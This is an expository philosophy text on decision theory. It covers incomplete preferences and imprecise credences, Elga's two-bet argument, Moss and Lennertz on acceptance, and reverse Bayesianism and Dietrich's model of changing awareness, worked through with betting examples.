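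Elliott, who is sympathetic to preference functionalism, gives a further reason to think that they don't. Savage's theorem assigns credences only to events, which don't depend on what the agent does. "I will eat dinner tomorrow" is not an event in this sense, because it depends partly on what the agent does, yet most people are confident that they will have dinner. Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn, deny that we have credences about our own options while we are choosing between them. Elliott finds this implausible. He is confident today that he will choose a drink with caffeine tomorrow, and tomorrow evening he will be confident that he did. It would be strange if his credence vanished while he was choosing and then returned. So something besides Savage's bets must help determine such credences, and Elliott thinks it is probably relevant to credences about events such as rain too.

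Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, reverses the usual order by starting with credences and utilities and asking which preferences they require. On the orthodox view, he observes, someone can't fail to prefer the option with the highest expected utility, because any credences and utilities that didn't fit her preferences wouldn't be hers. This turns the main norm of decision theory into a definition. If her credences and utilities exist independently of her preferences, she can violate the norm, and other people can criticise her for it.

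Easwaran builds up the required preferences in steps. If an agent ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, then she ought to prefer A to C. For example, if the traveller ought to be indifferent between the left box and the right box without its dollar, she ought to prefer the right box with the dollar to the left box. This reasoning relies on her credence in heads and her desire for a dollar, but it doesn't require her to have a utility for either city.

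Easwaran allows some gaps to remain at the end. Someone may be unable to compare a life in the army with a life in the priesthood. At each earlier stage, he checks that the preferences so far are consistent, and later stages add to them but never reverse them. The traveller similarly fills in her preferences one at a time. But Easwaran is working out what an agent's credences and utilities require, not describing how she makes up her mind, so gaps at an early stage may mean only that the theory is unfinished.

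Anyone who takes this approach has to explain where the numbers come from. Meacham and Weisberg think we should treat credence as a theoretical notion based on the everyday idea of confidence, and leave it to psychologists to find out how it works. This is less satisfying than a proof that gives exact numbers, but such a proof has to assume attitudes that most people don't have.

Neth suggests a position in between, on which an agent's judgments about which of two events is more likely are real psychological states, and her preferences are evidence of them. The numbers only represent these judgments. On this view, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek's Zen monk, who is indifferent between all outcomes, can still think that rain is more likely than snow. No bet can reveal what he expects, since he doesn't care whether he wins. The traveller can also be sure that rain is more likely than snow without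 having a credence of exactly 0.3.

### What the three views imply

On the complete-in-advance view, an agent has one exact credence in every event in the domain if she also satisfies Savage's other axioms and her prizes are worth the same in every state. If those credences consist in her preferences, then the traveller, who has a gap in her preferences, strictly speaking has no credences. A defender can avoid this conclusion by saying that the traveller has hidden preferences, or by adopting Neth's weaker conditions. But adopting the weaker conditions gives up one reason for requiring a complete ranking, since she could have credences without one.

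On the extendability view, each completion has its own credences. Suppose the traveller would rather stake $500 on rain than on a spinner with a one in four chance of winning, but would rather stake it on a spinner with a one in three chance than on rain. If these are her only relevant preferences, her completions put the probability of rain anywhere between 1/4 and 1/3. Rain is more likely than one in five on all of them, so she is committed to that judgment, but not to any exact probability. If her preferences link rain to Kyoto, as her view of the ticket did, one has to keep track of pairs of credences and utilities.

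The plausibility of the as-needed view depends largely on whether credences come from preferences. If they do, the traveller's credence in rain becomes more exact as she considers more bets. Suppose someone offers her a bet on a spinner with a 30 per cent chance of winning, and she forms a preference for betting on rain instead. Her credence narrows from "between 0.25 and 1/3" to "between 0.3 and 1/3", though she has learned nothing about the weather. If credences come first, she can have an exact credence in rain from the start and put off only her preferences between things like cities. This second version is easier to accept, because deciding to bet on rain can't make rain any likelier, whereas committing to Kyoto can give her a reason to go there, if Chang is right.

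## Credences settled only when a decision arises

The traveller cannot make rain more likely by betting on it, but she may have no credence in some proposition until a decision depends on it. If she forms one then, it should fit the credences she already has. Her evidence should also support it, and this condition is harder to meet.

### Fitting in a new credence

Suppose she has credence 0.6 that it will rain on Saturday (A) and 0.7 that it will rain on Sunday (B). She has never considered whether it will rain on both days. Then someone offers her insurance for a weekend trip. It costs $35 and pays $100 if both days are wet, so she needs a credence in "A and B". Call it x. Her other credences then fix how likely each kind of weekend is:

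| | Credence | If x = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on both days | x | 0.4 |
| Rain on Saturday only | 0.6 − x | 0.2 |
| Rain on Sunday only | 0.7 − x | 0.3 |
| No rain | x − 0.3 | 0.1 |

None of these can be negative, so x must lie between 0.3 and 0.6, and the insurance is worth between $30 and $60 to her. If she settles on 0.4, it is worth $40 and she should buy it. This also settles her credence in "A or B", which could have been anything from 0.7 to 1 but must now be 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.9.

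If she chose 0.2 instead, she could lose money whatever the weather. At her own prices, she would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains on Saturday and 70 cents for a similar bet on Sunday. She would also sell, for 20 cents, a bet that returns $1 if it rains on both days, so she would spend $1.10 overall. She would get back $1 if it rained on either day or both (if both, she would collect $2 and pay out $1) and nothing if it stayed dry.

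Credences are coherent if nobody can combine bets against the agent in this way. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if someone has coherent credences in some propositions, the values she can coherently give to a further proposition form an interval. Any value in the interval keeps the whole set coherent. Sometimes the interval is a single number, as it is for a dry Saturday, which must get 0.4. But it is never empty, so she can go on adding credences one at a time without reaching a proposition to which she can't give one. Even an endless series of exact credences, each coherent with those before it, leaves her with a coherent set. (An endless series of strict preferences, as we saw, can leave her without a completion.)

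De Finetti's extension theorem guarantees that an agent who settles credences as needed can keep them coherent, but a coherent credence can still be foolish. If the traveller settles on 0.4 for rain on both days, then after a wet Saturday her credence in rain on Sunday should be 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, slightly lower than before. If she knows that rain in this region usually lasts for several days, a wet Saturday should instead make her more confident of a wet Sunday, and a value like 0.55 for rain on both days would be more sensible. The theorem gives no grounds for preferring 0.55, because it takes into account only her credences, not her reasons for them.

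### Evidence too thin for a number

Sometimes the evidence does not seem to favour any exact credence. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It would be strange to insist that the chance of the next object being toothpaste is exactly 54 per cent, or 18, or 91. Many philosophers think one should have an imprecise credence here, such as the whole range from 10 to 80 per cent.

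James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, argues that imprecise credences "are the proper response to unspecific evidence." Kaplan, whose price lists left room for such gaps, calls the demand for exact credences "the sin of false precision." Their point applies even to people with the time and skill to work out a number, because unlimited computing power would not give someone with the same evidence about the bag a basis for choosing 54 over 53. It therefore doesn't help a defender of completeness to reply that decision theory is about ideal reasoners, since an ideal reasoner would presumably respond to her evidence correctly.

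However, the argument also raises a problem for the as-needed view. If the evidence makes every exact credence unreasonable, having to make a decision doesn't change that. The traveller may have no reason to rank Lisbon and Kyoto in advance, but she is free to form a preference once she has to choose. A credence, though, is supposed to reflect how likely something is, and being offered a bet on toothpaste gives her no evidence about what is in the bag.

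She has more freedom if the evidence permits several exact credences. She could then adopt one when she needs it, just as two people with the same evidence could reasonably adopt different ones. Elga, who holds that rationality requires exact credences, notes that his view allows for this.

### Refusing a certain five dollars

Elga argues that there is no acceptable account of how someone with an imprecise credence should act. He considers two bets on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

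| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Second bet | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Someone offers the traveller the first bet and then, as soon as she has answered, the second. She knows about both offers from the start and knows that she will learn nothing about H in between. For simplicity, she cares only about money and values it in proportion to its amount.

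If she has an exact credence p in H, the expected values are:

- First bet: 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p, which is positive if p is below 0.6.
- Second bet: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 0.4.

Any credence is below 0.6 or above 0.4, so she never refuses both. If hers is between 0.4 and 0.6, she accepts both and is certain to gain $5.

Now suppose her credence is the range from 0.1 to 0.8. The first bet is worth $12.50 at one end of the range and −$5 at the other, and the second is worth −$7.50 and $10. Under the natural rule, she may act on any value in her range, so she may refuse the first bet by relying on 0.8 and the second by relying on 0.1. She then ends up with nothing, although she knew she could have had $5 by accepting both bets. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would do this.

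The philosopher Isaac Levi accepts that she may refuse both bets. He thinks forbidding this would make our probability judgments too rigid over time. His view is reasonable if the second offer surprises her, since she may have had no reason to connect the two choices. It is much less convincing when she knows about both offers, because she can then compare whole plans, and refusing both is $5 worse than accepting both whether or not H is true. Elga admits that he has no further argument for his premise and asks readers to imagine the case vividly. But comparing plans seems to be enough of an argument, provided that rationality applies to plans as well as to single choices.

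She could avoid the problem by always using the midpoint of her range, which is 0.45 for a range of 0.1 to 0.8. She would then accept both bets, but a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would also have to be worth exactly $45 to her. If her evidence about the stranger's bag is too thin to support a credence of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how it could support a price of exactly $45.

Another proposal is that her choice narrows her credence. If she refuses the first bet, her range shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.8, and she will then want the second. This is the as-needed view applied to belief. Elga objects that she would be changing her opinion without any new evidence. Suppose she could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket that water would ruin. On this proposal, putting on the poncho would make her confident of rain, and the jacket would make her confident of dry weather,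 though she knows her clothes have no effect on the weather.

The objection is convincing against someone who chooses first and forms her credence afterwards. It is weaker if she first thinks about the clouds, settles on 0.7, and puts on the poncho for that reason. Even if her evidence permitted 0.7 all along, she must be able to say, while looking at the clouds, why she settled on it rather than 0.3. If she chose between them as she might choose between two hot drinks, she can cite her credence as a reason for wearing the poncho, but she has little support for that reason.

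Elga also rejects rules that use past choices, on much the same ground as Gustafsson, so the earlier doubts about separability apply here too.

### Acting on a credence without believing it

The philosopher Sarah Moss agrees with Elga that whenever someone acts, she must act as if she had an exact credence, but denies that she must have one. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) explains that, for Moss, an agent with an imprecise credence identifies with one of the exact values in its range when she decides. She may identify with a different value later, even if she has learned nothing.

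Moss's example is a woman whose elderly mother must move in either with her or with her sister in a distant city. After agonising, the woman concludes that her mother would probably be happier with her. A friend then offers her 5,000 air miles for five local bus tickets. She refuses, because her mother would use the tickets. The next morning, with no new evidence, she has second thoughts and now expects her mother to live with her sister. Another friend offers her six bus tickets for 5,000 air miles. She refuses again, because she will need the miles for visits. By accepting both offers she would have gained a bus ticket. Moss thinks the woman has changed her mind and done nothing irrational, even if she knew both offers were coming.

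The case is persuasive partly because the woman slept on the question. Moss thinks people usually can't change which value they identify with quickly and without effort, so someone who refused both of Elga's bets in a row would usually be irrational. But that depends on human psychology, and an unusually flexible person could refuse both. What happens depends on which credence she adopts for each bet:

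| Credence for the first bet | Credence for the second bet | Bets she accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 (kept) | Second only | Wins $15 if H, loses $10 otherwise |
| 0.3 | 0.3 (kept) | First only | Loses $10 if H, wins $15 otherwise |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Neither | Nothing |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Both | Wins $5 |

If she keeps the credence she adopted, she never gives up the $5, and it doesn't matter that she had no exact credence before the first offer. If she drops it, she may do well or badly, and she can even make trades that guarantee a loss. Suppose she adopts a credence of 0.7 in rain and pays $65 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, then adopts 0.3 and sells the ticket for $35. She has lost $30 whatever the weather, although each trade looked good to her at the time.

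Keeping the adopted credence seems to bring back Elga's complaint about the poncho, since she would go on using 0.7 without evidence for it. Lennertz avoids this by explaining identification as acceptance, an idea he takes from the philosophers Michael Bratman and L. Jonathan Cohen. Accepting something means taking it for granted in a particular piece of reasoning, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that her client is innocent. A builder who has price ranges from several subcontractors may accept, for planning purposes, that each will charge the maximum, without coming to believe that they will.

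In the same way, the traveller can accept that the probability of rain is 0.7 while her credence still ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Putting on the poncho doesn't make her more confident of rain, and if a friend asks about the weather, she should still say she has no idea. She can therefore settle on a number when a decision requires one without pretending that her evidence supports it. This is the most plausible form of the as-needed view for credences.

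Lennertz thinks an agent may accept different probabilities in different inquiries, as a student may use Newton's laws in one class and Einstein's in the next. But switching within a single inquiry, he says, is fickle and defeats the purpose of accepting anything. He counts Elga's two bets as a single inquiry, so the agent should keep the probability she accepted for the first bet.

It is not always clear what counts as a single inquiry. The philosopher Seamus Bradley raises a case based on an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". An expected utility maximiser must give blue a probability below 1/3 to make the first choice and above 1/3 to make the second. If Moss forbids quick switches to deal with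 Elga's bets, she seems to forbid this common pattern too. Lennertz replies that the two choices belong to different inquiries, because a cautious person has reason to assume there are few blue marbles in the first and many in the second.

The cases differ in a simpler way. A bet on red and a bet on "not red" together pay exactly one prize whichever marble is drawn, and so do a bet on blue and a bet on "not blue". Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices therefore passes up no guaranteed money by switching, whereas someone who refuses both of Elga's bets passes up a guaranteed $5. This difference is a better reason to keep one number in Elga's case than the claim that his bets form a single inquiry.

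An agent who fills a gap in her credences shouldn't always pick one of the values she was undecided between. In another of Moss's cases, a woman has evidence that makes it either 99 per cent or 1 per cent likely that her team won last night, but she can't work out which. She will get $100 for guessing the result correctly, and for $20 she can first ask a friend who knows it. Guessing that the team won is worth $99 if she adopts 99 per cent, and guessing that it lost is worth $99 if she adopts 1 per cent. Asking is worth only $80, so she shouldn't ask on either value, yet asking is obviously sensible. Lennertz lets her accept something near 50 per cent, which makes a guess worth only about $50 and asking the better choice.

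### Possibilities she had not thought of

So far, the traveller has always known what the possibilities were. Now suppose that her prospective landlord in Kyoto has not answered her letter. She can think of two explanations, that he is away and that he has decided not to rent to her, and gives each a credence of 0.5. Then a friend suggests that the letter never arrived.

De Finetti's theorem doesn't help here. Her two credences already add up to 1, so the only coherent credence in a third explanation that excludes the others is zero. If she wants to take her friend's suggestion seriously, she has to lower at least one of her old credences.

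In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) propose that she lower her credences in the two old explanations in proportion. If she gives the new explanation 0.1, the other two share the remaining 0.9 in the same ratio as before, so each falls from 0.5 to 0.45. This reverses the usual Bayesian rule for learning from evidence, which removes possibilities and scales up the rest. If she later learns that the letter did arrive, which rules out the new explanation, she divides each 0.45 by 0.9 and returns to 0.5. The rule doesn't determine how much credence the new explanation should get, so she has to settle that herself.

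They derive the rule from preferences. Suppose that, before her friend spoke, she was indifferent between winning $100 if the landlord is away and winning $100 if he has decided against her. Neither bet pays anything if the letter got lost, the possibility her friend raised. If a possibility in which two bets have the same result should not affect how she ranks them, she should still be indifferent after hearing of this one. She must then still consider the two old explanations equally likely. This assumption is close to Savage's sure-thing principle, but it relates her preferences before and after she becomes aware of something. A further axiom is that her ranking of lotteries with known chances also stays the same.

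Karni and Vierø build states from the acts and consequences the agent knows about. Each state assigns a consequence to every act, so two acts and two consequences give four states. If she discovers a third consequence, there are nine states. If she instead discovers a third act, there are eight, because each old state divides in two. Columbus discovered a new consequence when he came upon a continent, having considered only sinking, turning back and reaching India. An agent may also discover that an act can have a consequence she had ruled out. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without knowing that the water bred the mosquitoes that spread yellow fever.

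These discoveries are a problem for the complete-in-advance view. Columbus had not conceived of discovering America, so he could not have ranked it against a safe return. A defender can say that a rational agent ranks only what she can conceive of at the time. Karni and Vierø assume a complete ranking at each level of awareness. But the agent must then form new preferences whenever her awareness grows, so some of her preferences still have to wait.

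She might try to prepare for surprises by reserving some credence for "something I haven't thought of". If she had given this 0.1 from the start, and 0.45 to each of the other explanations, then by de Finetti's theorem she could give the lost letter any credence from 0 to 0.1 without changing her existing credences. Karni and Vierø (2014) model agents who anticipate discoveries of this kind and assign a utility even to consequences they cannot describe. It seems reasonable for an agent to have a credence in being surprised, but it is harder to believe that she has an exact utility for the surprise when she doesn't know whether it will be, for example, a new continent or a new disease.

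### Must the old ratios stay the same?

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that new awareness can reasonably change the ratios. In one of their cases, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just good friends. Someone then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. This possibility had not occurred to him, and he now thinks friendship is much more likely, relative to an affair, than he did before.

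A defender of the rule can redescribe the case. Suppose the agent's credences were 0.8 in an affair and 0.2 in an ordinary friendly visit. If he then gives the party 0.5, the others fall to 0.4 and 0.1, still in the ratio of four to one. His credence that the two are friends rises only because the party is a new way for them to be friends.

Another of their cases is harder to redescribe. Someone wonders whether the foreign film at her local cinema is a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that its language may be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner would prefer a film with easy language, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. She has subdivided the two possibilities she already had, without discovering a third genre.

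The defender could split the agent's reasoning into two steps. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 in each genre and, on noticing the question of language, considers easy and difficult language equally likely. She thinks 70 per cent of films with easy language are thrillers, and 30 per cent of those with difficult language, so her credence in each genre is still 0.5. She then considers the owner's tastes and raises her credence in easy language to 0.8. Her credence in a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. On this account, the ratio between her credences in the two genres changes only in the second step. But she learns nothing in that step, because she already knew the owner's tastes and had not seen that they mattered. If growing awareness includes seeing that something one already knew is relevant, it can change the ratios.

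Anna Mahtani shows that the rule can conflict with itself. Suppose a guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. She hears someone singing in the shower and gives credence 0.5 to its being Bob and 0.5 to its being the landlord. As far as she knows, Bob is the only tenant, so she also has credence 0.5 that the singer is a tenant. Then she realizes that there may be another tenant. Under the rule, she must keep Bob and the landlord equally likely. It seems she must also keep "a tenant" and "the landlord" equally likely. She can do both only if she gives zero credence to the possibility that the singer is the other tenant.

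She could apply the rule to just one of the two descriptions:

| Old possibilities | Bob | Other tenant | Landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bob" and "the landlord" | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| "A tenant" and "the landlord" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Which row is right depends on why she began with 0.5. If she had compared the voice with the two men's voices, the first row seems better, since adding a third person doesn't make the singing sound more like either of them. If she had reasoned that the landlord uses this shower as often as all the tenants together, the second row seems better. The rule is sensible once she knows which of her old judgments to keep, but she has to look at her reasons to know that.

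### Savage's theorem for a changing list

Savage's theory fixes the states and consequences, whereas Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, lets both vary with the context. An agent's list of states may leave something out, as when a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant doesn't think of tsunamis. It may also be too coarse, as when the planner thinks of a tsunami but not of the direction it might come from. The agent's list of consequences can fall short in the same two ways.

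Dietrich adapts Savage's axioms to this setting and proves that an agent obeys them if and only if she maximises expected utility in each context and revises her attitudes between contexts by three rules:

- The utilities of consequences she conceives of in both contexts change only in their zero and unit.
- The probabilities of events made up of states she conceives of in both contexts keep their ratios.
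- Enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, have the same probability in every context where she considers them.

If her awareness never changes, this is simply Savage's theorem.

How the second rule applies to the singing in the shower depends on which kind of limited awareness the guest had. If her old state was "Bob is singing", it left out the other tenant. Both old states survive, and they must stay equally likely. If her old state was "a tenant is singing", it was too coarse, and two finer states have replaced it. Only the landlord's state survives, and the rule doesn't constrain how its probability compares with those of the new states. Nor does the rule constrain the probabilities in the film example, because both genres are divided by language. Dietrich's axioms therefore avoid these counterexamples, but partly because they require less. They even allow someone to consider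 a war between two countries likely when she thinks of it as a single event, and unlikely once she divides it into an attack by one country and an attack by the other.

Unlike Savage's agent, Dietrich's doesn't need to have infinitely many states in mind at once. She only needs to be able to make her states finer, for example by considering more coin tosses. Dietrich suggests that people become aware of a coin toss when and because one of their options depends on it, since forming such concepts takes effort. This is very close to the as-needed view. But his first axiom requires her to rank completely all the acts she can conceive of in each context, including Savage's impossible ones. John could wait until he is in the kitchen to think about eggs, but he would then have to rank all 36 acts.

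The rules also allow a kind of inconsistency between contexts. Dietrich points out that an agent may give states A and B equal probability in one context, B and C equal probability in another, and A and C unequal probabilities in a third. Suppose the traveller's flight may be cancelled because of a strike, fog or a breakdown, but she only ever thinks of two causes at a time. She might consider a strike as likely as fog and fog as likely as a breakdown, but a breakdown more likely than a strike. Any two of these contexts share only one cause, so there are no ratios for the second rule to preserve.

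A dealer who could control what she thinks about could profit from this. Suppose she holds a bet that pays $100 if there is a strike. He mentions breakdowns, and she pays $5 to swap it for a bet on a breakdown. He then mentions fog and pays her a cent to switch to a bet on fog. Finally, he mentions strikes again and pays her another cent to switch back to the strike bet. She ends up with her original bet and $4.98 less. She can protect herself as the coin-flipper does, by drawing inferences from her earlier judgments, but then she has to think about all three causes together.
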